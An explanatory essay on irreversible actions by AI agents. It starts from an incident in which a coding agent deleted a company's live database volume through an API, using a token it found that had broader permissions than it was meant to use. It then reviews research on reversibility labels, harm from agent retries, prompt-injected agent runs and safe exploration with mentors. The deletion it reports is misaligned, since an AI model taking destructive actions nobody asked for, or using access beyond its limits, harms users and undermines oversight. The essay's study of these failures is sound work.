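The request that deleted the PocketOS database contained a delete command and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. With a different identifier, it might have removed a test volume that nobody needed. A gambler who sees his bankroll fall from ten units to five to one can stop, but PocketOS went from complete records to a three-month-old copy in one step.

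The harm the request would do depended on two facts that were not in it. The first was that a live service relied on the volume. Crane thinks the API should have responded with a warning that named the service. The second was the route the request took. Until that week, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing their systems, had 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted the volume immediately. The ruin barrier therefore depended on which interface the agent used.

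The agent could have found out more than it did. In the explanation that Crane published, it listed checks it had skipped, such as reading Railway's documentation and finding out whether the staging and live systems shared the volume. Nothing displayed the barrier, but a careful agent would have made these checks before a deletion that nobody had asked for.

The agent's written instructions forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is the program that keeps the history of a project's code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent would have had to extend the rule by analogy. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

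### Labelling actions by whether someone can undo them

If a request doesn't show whether it can be undone, software can attach a label with that information. Three papers from 2026 propose such labels for AI agents' actions: *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang), *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues) and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi).

| After the action | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
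|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Idempotent | Not rated | R0, no effect |
| Exact return is possible | Reversible | T1, or T2 if a stated condition holds | R1, restorable |
| Return is possible at a limited cost | Compensable | T3 | R2, compensable |
| Return needs another person or open-ended effort | No separate class | No separate class | R3, hard to recover |
| No return | Irreversible | T4 and T5 | R4, irreversible |

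The papers use similar classes but sort the same actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4, because deleting it doesn't make readers forget it. Kang and colleagues treat a shopper's return of a delivered item as irreversible, because it has effects outside the shop's records.

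Zhai and colleagues study a user who changes his mind while the agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, making up for it involves some loss. If the conflicting action was irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the request. They prove this for any planner, though the proof does little more than apply the definitions.

The useful part is an algorithm that looks for the earliest conflicting action it can't exactly reverse, undoes the work from that point, and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a language model, the algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for restarting. It threw away 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for restarting. The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, so the test didn't cover the mistake the PocketOS agent made.

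Kang and colleagues use the labels to block actions. Before an agent changes anything, their program searches a hand-written table for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It scores each step between 0 and 1, according to how much the reversal would lose, and takes the lowest score. If that score is below 0.80, or the table has no such sequence, the program blocks the change.

They tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse at the shop. The program refused one model's attempts to process returns 150 times, probably blocking many returns that customers wanted.

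Kang and colleagues also tested a version that allowed only T1 reversals, which are exact and unconditional. The airline's table contained none, so the program refused almost every change. The model gained 0.087 points under this near-total ban, compared with 0.080 under the full table. The difference is within the noise, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any benefit beyond refusing everything.

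Waghmare and Sufi reach a similar result with a different method. They labelled 536 real tools for agents and applied the rules to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, an attacker had tricked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that requires a person's approval before any change would have caught 18. Their own rule caught all 29, but it caught the 11 that the simple rule missed only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The two rules interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs about equally often, with 1,904 and 1,895 requests for approval.

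So the labels have not yet done clearly better than treating every change as dangerous. They are also unreliable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with suggestions from an AI system, his rating matched the original label for only 75 and was stricter for 67.

The barrier is hard to see partly because the same action can be reversible in one place and final in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. In a plain text box, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In an editor with formatting, it was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" is right in every case, and no single label for "delete volume" could be right while Railway's dashboard and API treated the request differently. Waghmare and Sufi's system puts any action it doesn't recognise in R4 and asks, which is the right default for a hidden barrier.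 But this works only if the request passes through the system, and the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway.

### Recovery can add to the damage

An exact undo can destroy later work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A method that compared the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, and when both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. PocketOS faced a larger version of this problem. Its customers had worked from the three-month-old copy for two days, so replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased whatever they had entered in that time.

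Agents often make things worse when they try to repair an error. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recordings of agents that write short programs to operate simulated applications, such as an online shop. If a program fails at its third instruction, the first two have already taken effect. The agent sees an error message, rewrites the program and runs it again.

They drew 200 such failures at random, and the databases showed that part of the program had taken effect in 145. In 30 of the 143 cases they could judge, the agent then caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%, with an interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the 30 agents repeated an earlier action, such as placing an order twice. Four deleted the user's data, and six took a new wrong action, such as ordering a product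 nobody had asked for.

Almost all the confirmed cases come from the shopping application, and most of the recent ones come from one setup with a small model. Some of the wrong orders might have happened even without the failure. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often today's best agents cause harm in this way.

The usual protection against repeats is to give each operation an identifier and ignore any operation whose identifier has already been used. In a pilot of 17 cases, the model gave the same operation a new identifier each time, and the harm did not measurably fall. Recognising repeats by their content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It would also have flagged actions that the task required in 30 cases, for instance when the agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to fill it again.

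### Making one large stake into several small ones

A football bettor who is unsure of his edge can bet a penny. Deleting a storage volume can't be scaled down in the same way, but engineers have several ways to make an action smaller or delay when it becomes final.

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. It is the closest equivalent to Ferguson's bettor, who watches a toss without staking anything. Railway's dashboard already lists changes to a project for the customer to review before they take effect. A dry run protects only against the consequences it lists. If it had reported only "this will delete volume 3d2c42fb", the agent would have learned nothing new, but it might have stopped the agent by naming the live service and its backups.

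Narrow permissions limit the damage a mistake can do, just as leaving most of his money at home limits what a gambler can lose. A token that worked only in the staging environment could not have touched the live database. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's project tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. So if the web domains belonged to the live service, a project token for managing them could still have deleted that service's data. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by type of operation.

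Railway now steers agents towards an interface with short-lived credentials and a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab says an agent cannot go rogue there, but that holds only if no token with broader permissions is stored on the same machine. The PocketOS agent got around its limits by finding such a token.

A delay before deletion gives people time to cancel it. Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have saved the data. The same delay would not protect an archive that somebody opens once a year, because the deletion would probably go unnoticed until it was final.

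With a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a few users first and to everyone later. Take a company with 2,000 customers, where one update in 50 damages the data of every customer it reaches. If the company releases each update to everyone at once, it damages 40 customers' data per update on average. Suppose it releases to 20 customers, then to 200, then to all, and at each of the first two stages the staff catch a faulty update nine times in ten. The average falls to

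(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 + 0.01 × 2,000) / 50 ≈ 1.1

Making the change in stages lowers the average only if the fault appears early. If the damage becomes visible only after a month and each stage lasts a day, the average is 40 again. The company must also be able to change customers' data separately, which a single shared database may not allow.

These methods can also create the half-finished states that Trofimov and Novikov studied, since an agent that makes ten small changes can fail after the fourth. Splitting an action is safest when every part can be either delayed or undone.

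### A sent message

Zhai and colleagues observe that a better planner can't unsend an email. A sender can prepare a draft, restrict who may receive it, or hold it in the outbox for a minute, but these only help before the message is sent. Sending a newsletter to one person in a hundred first can limit the harm from an embarrassing mistake, but if a message contains a customer's medical records, the first recipient already has all of them.

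A later message can correct what a reader believes, but it can't take back what the reader has learned. Similarly, the sender of a settled payment can ask for the money back but can't compel the recipient to return it. For such actions the stake is all or nothing, so the agent can only send, hold back or ask somebody first.

### A reserve that the agent cannot reach

Most of the seven assumptions fail for PocketOS. The lost records and the rental firms' lost Saturday can't be added into one number, and an agent's years of good work would not bring back a deleted booking. Crane could not measure the reserve, and the agent could not see the barrier in the request. The mistake harmed PocketOS and its customers but not the agent. The other two assumptions hold only as far as engineers make them true, by dividing the stakes and by letting an agent make its mistakes on copies, where people can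 learn how often it goes wrong.

An agent can't use the Kelly criterion to set a stake without an observable bankroll or a known barrier. The insurer's rule of holding a reserve still applies if one event can't destroy both the reserve and what it protects. For a database, this means keeping a backup that the agent can't delete with any of its credentials and that somebody has restored at least once.

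## One action may be a trap: what a learner can guarantee, and when it must ask

PocketOS got its records back because there was a copy the agent could not reach. Some harms cannot be undone by restoring a copy, and an agent may have no way to tell whether an action it has never tried will cause one.

In the simplest version of the problem, an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a place where every later reward is 1, the other to a place where every later reward is 0, and the agent can leave neither. It cannot tell beforehand which action is which. Marcus Hutter gave this example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

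No learner can guarantee a good result here. Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p. In one possible world the first action leads to Heaven, and in the other the second does. The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so p is the same in both worlds. Over T steps, the best policy in each world earns T. The agent's expected reward is pT in the first world and (1 − p)T in the second, so its regret is (1 − p)T in the first and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives the best guarantee, but it sends the agent to Hell half the time.

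A bettor can learn the odds of an unfamiliar coin by placing small bets whose losses he can survive. The agent in the Heaven or Hell problem can't test an action on a small scale, and it learns which action was which only when it can no longer use the information.

### What happens to an agent that explores anyway

Most learning algorithms try every action, and Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that those with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent picks one of its ten actions at random on one step in 100, and one of the ten is a trap, it has a one in 1,000 chance of entering the trap on each step. Its chance of still being free is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

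Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents whose performance approaches the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing every course of action, because in some environment the untested one is the best. Unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, any event the agent could bring about will then either happen or become permanently out of reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent in the real world that can't harm itself can do very little. They compare the agent to a patient in a psychiatric hospital, where staff know that even a pen can be used for self-harm.

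An agent stuck in a trap also satisfies their definition of optimal performance, because no policy could do better from where it is.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Researchers avoid the Heaven or Hell problem by assuming it does not arise, giving the agent knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help.

Most of them assume that every error is recoverable. The environment may reset after each episode, or the agent may be able to get from any state to any other. Some make the assumption less obviously, by scoring the agent only against the best it could still achieve from its present position. By that measure, an agent in Hell has a perfect score from its second step onwards. These assumptions suit a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

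Prior knowledge can take the form of a known safety limit or a policy that is known to be safe, like the cautious driving controller in Li and colleagues' work. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that methods built on a safe policy usually need two further facts: the policy stays inside the limit by a known margin, and no single step can do more than a certain amount of harm. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.02 per step, the safe policy costs 0.01, and an untried action can cost at most 1. If the agent tries unknown actions with probability p, it stays within the limit as long as

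(1 − p) × 0.01 + p × 1 ≤ 0.02

so it can experiment on about one step in 100. If the worst cost is 1,000, it can experiment on one step in 100,000. If the worst cost has no ceiling, it can never experiment.

The remaining assumption is that the agent has a mentor, a trusted supervisor it can ask what to do in its current situation. The agent can then solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one question, and the important issue is how many questions it needs when it meets a new situation at every step.

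### Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give every action in every state a number μ between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened before. The agent wants to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Since each μ already assumes survival up to that point, the steps don't have to be independent. The agent never sees these numbers, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns by asking the mentor, who shows what he would do in the present state.

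Small risks compound quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. To raise that chance to 99%, it has to keep the risk on each step to about one in 100,000.

Kelly's method applies at this point. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T) = ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_T

For the agent above, each term is about −0.001, and 1,000 of them add up to about −1, the logarithm of 37%. Kelly's sum for a gambler has the same form but includes positive terms, because a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and the logarithm of 1.2 is positive. The agent's factors never exceed 1, so its logarithms are never positive and no later success can raise a total that an earlier risk has lowered.

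The logarithm also causes trouble when an action has no chance of avoiding catastrophe, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If both the mentor and the agent meet such a step, their regret is one infinity minus another, which is undefined. Plaut and his co-authors avoid this in the 2025 paper by assuming, for the logarithmic version, that every chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least some μ₀ > 0. Their bound on regret is then proportional to 1/μ₀. If the worst action leaves a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is a million times larger than if every chance were near 1.

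Logarithms suit bankrolls better than chances of survival. Falling from certain survival to one chance in 1,000 lowers the logarithm by 6.9, and so does falling from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Treating the two falls equally makes sense for a bankroll, which can grow back from a thousandth of its size, but for survival nearly all the harm is in the first fall. The 2024 paper avoids the problem by defining regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The 2025 paper also bounds a plain sum of the differences at each step, which stays finite even when a chance of survival is zero.

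The usual test, that regret should grow more slowly than T, is too weak for catastrophes. Regret of √T would pass it. But if each unit of regret were a catastrophe, the agent would have caused 100 of them after 10,000 steps, with an average still close to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and, when T is larger, asks about smaller departures from what it has seen.

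### Similar states call for similar actions

An agent in the real world hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's old answers to new situations. Plaut and his co-authors assume that this works when the situations are close, which they call local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s. Then

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

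The left side is the safety that the agent loses in state s by doing what the mentor did in s′, and L is a fixed number. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray: the right response to a 3 mm spot is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, measuring distance by size alone would be wrong, and a good measure would treat the two spots as far apart.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves this by constructing an example. The state is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two buttons is safe, chosen by a coin toss. The other is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000. The danger rises gradually, so local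 generalization holds.

An agent with a million steps and 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 sections. On about 900,000 steps it is in a section it hasn't learned about and has to guess, so it presses the wrong button about 450,000 times. Each wrong press carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11. The agent's chance of avoiding all of them is roughly one in 77,000, while the mentor, who knows every button, is never at risk.

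With 10,000 well-placed questions, the agent would avoid catastrophe in this world, but over a longer run it would fail again in a world with more sections.

### Follow a default, and ask when the state is unfamiliar

The world of buttons is hopeless because the mentor's rule can follow any pattern at all. The positive result assumes instead that his rule belongs to a known family of limited flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. For rules that choose between two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 40 metres and carries on at 20. Ten well-chosen questions narrow c down to about a thousandth of its range. (The result also needs chance to spread the states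 out, so that no opponent can pick each one exactly, or else a stricter limit on the family.)

At each step, the agent in the 2025 paper does the following:

1. A default learner, which keeps a weight for every rule in the family, draws an action at random in proportion to the weights of the rules that recommend it.
2. The agent looks for the nearest past state in which the mentor chose that same action.
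3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what he does, and stores the state with his answer.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the default action.

The agent asks the mentor anyway on a small random share of steps, then lowers the weight of every rule that disagreed with the answer.

The third step limits the extra risk from each mistake. If the default action is wrong but the mentor chose it in a state less than ε away, local generalization limits the extra risk to L × ε. The default learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the total extra risk is at most that number times L × ε.

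When the state is a single number and L is 1, an agent with a million steps asks about 32,000 random questions and sets ε at 0.001. It makes about 32 mistakes, and its total extra chance of catastrophe is about 3%. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which could make them all much larger.

### Environments with irreversible changes

In the 2024 paper's model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of states, so the agent can never end up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. The paper left open whether the same approach could work when actions change the environment permanently, nobody resets it, and the agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

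Plaut and colleagues answered yes a year later, with the same algorithm. They run the mentor and the agent for T steps each from the same start and compare the total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, as it should be. The proof treats a harmful departure from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. The total probability of such a departure is small, and it can reduce the reward by at most 1 on each remaining step. So the regret is at most (T + 1) times that probability.

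That multiplication makes the regret large. If n numbers describe the state, the small probability shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table illustrates this, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps until the average falls to 1% |
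|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

An agent may need a very large number of questions to have an old answer near every possible state. To be within about 0.1 of any point, it needs about 10 answers on a line and about 10 billion in ten dimensions. At that rate, a camera image with thousands of dimensions would require far more than 10²¹ answers, which is more than the number of decisions a robot would have made at a thousand a second since the Big Bang. A good encoding could reduce the image to far fewer dimensions.

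Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that examples collected beforehand would help a lot, because the agent starts out knowing nothing and learns only from its questions. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in a world with traps, but it gives little reason to expect that a real agent would do so soon.

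### A pessimistic agent

Two earlier designs rely more on what the agent knows at the start. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that begins with a very large set of possible worlds and a probability for each, which it updates as it observes. It lists the worlds from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst result across the list is best.

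To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks if that mentor would do better in that world than the agent's pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if the agent's estimate for every plan is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero.

Their safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognise within certain limits on time and memory, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event.

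The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, observations can't distinguish the two, so the copy never becomes less plausible relative to the true world. If the list is long enough to include the copy, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks.

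The designers don't have to define a catastrophe, but β may have to be very close to 1. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. If that probability was one in a billion, β has to be within a hundred-billionth of 1 to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true world and its twins gain probability. The theorem also protects only against events that haven't happened before. Once the mentor has caused an event and rewards have continued, the event's twin is ruled out and the agent is free to cause the event again.

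The agent can surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a coin, heads gives twice as much reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more often. But nobody can compute this agent in a complex world, and the theorems put no limit on how long the long run is.

### An adviser who is safe but mediocre

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds, one of which is the true one. It can delegate any action to an adviser, who may choose badly as long as he never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability.

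The agent draws one world from its list and follows the best plan for that world over a stretch of steps. Before each action, it delegates to the adviser if any world still on the list implies that the adviser would never take that action. The agent then learns that the action the adviser takes is safe, and it lowers the probability of worlds that made this choice unlikely. It removes any world whose probability falls too low.

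For an agent that plans over a horizon of H steps, the bound on regret grows as H^(3/4) and the bound on delegations as H^(1/4), which is about 32 delegations for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. Both bounds also include a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of worlds on the list. With 100 worlds this factor is 1,000, and the bound on regret is useless until the horizon passes a trillion steps.

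| | Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mentor needs | A fixed rule from a known family | A rule to which the agent gave some probability | No entry into traps, and sometimes the best action |
| What the agent needs | An exact measure of familiarity | A prior that includes the true world | A finite list that includes the true world |
| Reward compared with | The mentor | The mentor, whom it may surpass | The best possible policy |
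| Main weakness | Very slow with many dimensions | No rate, and nobody can compute it | Finitely many states, and large constants |

### The mentor must know

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, so if the mentor gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time, the agent's guarantee is also roughly 37%. Their 2024 paper says that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

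Bad advice can be worse than none. In simulations from *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), bandit algorithms received data from a flawed expert. When the expert chose at random among the wrong actions, the data brought no improvement in the worst case. When the data came mostly from a different, misleading world, the learner had higher regret than one with no expert. A misled learner in these ordinary bandits can still find out the truth by trying other actions, but an agent that has followed bad advice into a trap can't.

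What the agent asks the mentor to do also matters. In all three designs, the mentor chooses the action himself. Many other proposals have him watch the agent and step in, but Cohen and Hutter warn that he may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. They might trust him never to take such a sequence by accident, because it is too complicated, but the agent could still think of it and ask him to approve it. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, believed that the token in his files could only manage web domains. If the agent had asked him whether it could use the token, he might well have agreed.

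### The mentor must answer in time

All these models give the agent the mentor's answer before it acts, but waiting is also an action, and the agent can use it only where it is safe. Waiting would have been easy in the case of the PocketOS deletion, since nothing would have been lost by delaying until Monday. A car on a motorway, however, covers about 150 metres in the five seconds a passenger might take to look up and understand the situation.

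The figures above imply that the mentor would answer about 32,000 questions in a million steps when one number describes the state. At one answer a minute, that is about 13 working weeks. With ten numbers, it is more than 500,000 questions, or about four years' work. The share of steps with a question falls over time, but slowly. A company with 1,000 such agents would need 1,000 times as much help unless the agents could pool the answers.

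### The mentor must have seen comparable situations

Apart from its random questions, the algorithm in the 2025 paper asks only when a state is unfamiliar, so its safety depends on a perfect measure of familiarity. Its designers acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar inputs "remains a major open problem". The football agents' programs, for example, had no Premier League results for Luton but still produced a forecast for the club.

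A mentor has the same limit. His answers are reliable where he or somebody else has experience to draw on, but he is guessing about a risk that no mentor has ever seen.

### When nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, for a reward of 0. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

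This last assumption lets the agent learn from mild losses. Suppose L is 1. If acting in one situation gave a reward of 0.6, acting is worthwhile in any situation within a distance of 0.6. If the reward was −0.5, acting is harmful anywhere within 0.5, and the agent abstains there from then on. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and only where it hasn't yet established that acting is harmful. The radius of that region grows with the length of the run. The agent's average regret goes to zero if the situations come from a fixed distribution, though slowly when there are many dimensions.

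Liaw and Plaut also prove where this fails. An agent that acts on its first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have infinite expected regret, because a few inputs may be so unfamiliar that their losses dominate the average. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely begin learning and can do no better than always abstain.

Ferguson's bettor, who bets nothing on the first toss, still sees how the coin lands, but an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened had it acted. Abstaining also requires an option that is always safe, which a parked robot has but a surgical robot halfway through an operation does not.

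### The assumptions that fail at a trap

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the agent can lose only its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its score falls when that chance does. So the agent's losses are measured by one number and it bears its own ruin, as a bettor does, but only because the model defines it that way.

The other five assumptions fail. The agent can't read the number. A record of 1,000 safe steps doesn't rule out a risk of one in 1,000 per step, since 37% of agents with that risk would have the same record. No later gain makes up for a risk already taken. The agent can't safely learn the odds of an action that may be a trap by trying it. Nobody marks the barrier beforehand, and the agent must either take an action in full or not take it at all.

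Kelly's logarithm still turns the product into a sum, but the agent has no stake to set. Ferguson's rule of risking nothing until there is some evidence still applies. The agent has to get that evidence from a mentor, or from situations similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake there would be minor.

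## Risks with no record: the 1945 bomb test and the bet on AI

A mentor can help an agent only if someone has faced a similar situation before. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion until the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, set one off at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some of its physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They couldn't learn the odds by trying, so they had to rely on a calculation.

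### How a bomb might ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, calculated that the heat of a bomb might start runaway fusion in the air, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, who became head of the laboratory's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

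Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They finished it in August 1946, a year after the test, but the wartime reasoning was probably similar:

1. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Because they repel each other, they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which means the air has to be extremely hot.
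2. The fragments from each fusion heat the air around them.
3. Hot air also loses energy. Its electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes.
4. The fire spreads only if, at some temperature, fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away.

Konopinski and his co-authors measured the margin with a ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

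A nuclear fire in the air goes out if it loses energy faster than fusion produces it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists who calculated the risk deliberately exaggerated it, for example by assuming that two nuclei react whenever they touch.

Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. They called the shrinking margin "the only disquieting feature" in a passage that Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces.

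No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region has to be large because fast fragments escape from a small one before they can warm it. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius would take the energy from completely fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a further safeguard from LA-602, a process Arthur Compton had discovered two decades earlier. Light takes energy from hot electrons when it collides with them, so a large region of hot air cools even faster than the first calculation suggests.

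The three physicists still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, did that work and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a detonation.

### Three in a million

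The probability often quoted for the danger at Trinity comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. In her account, he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have given such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account.

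A safety factor of 1.6 can't be turned into a probability. It measures how far the energy gains fall short of the losses if the physics is right. The chance of a fire was the chance that the physicists had missed something big enough to close that gap, and they had no formula for calculating that chance. They were in the same position as a gambler who knows how many units he has but not the odds of the coin.

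If Compton did mean it, his threshold was high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with the limits governments set on radiation, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if nobody puts any value on future generations.

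### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and it produced 15. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, and those reactions supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

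The designers worked at Los Alamos, understood fusion well and knew the stakes were high. Their result was wrong by a factor of two to four. An error of that size in the energy gain would have eliminated LA-602's margin of 1.6.

But the designers of Castle Bravo wanted their best estimate of the yield, so an omission could leave the true figure higher or lower, whereas Konopinski and his co-authors wanted an upper bound on the danger, so they deliberately overestimated the fusion rate. An overlooked reaction would have had to more than offset that overestimate, and even then a bomb would have had to reach the required temperature. The 1954 failure is a reason to distrust any single calculation, but a weaker reason to think the one about the atmosphere was wrong.

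### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small probabilities. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually face is

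P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. One such argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would be almost the same, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

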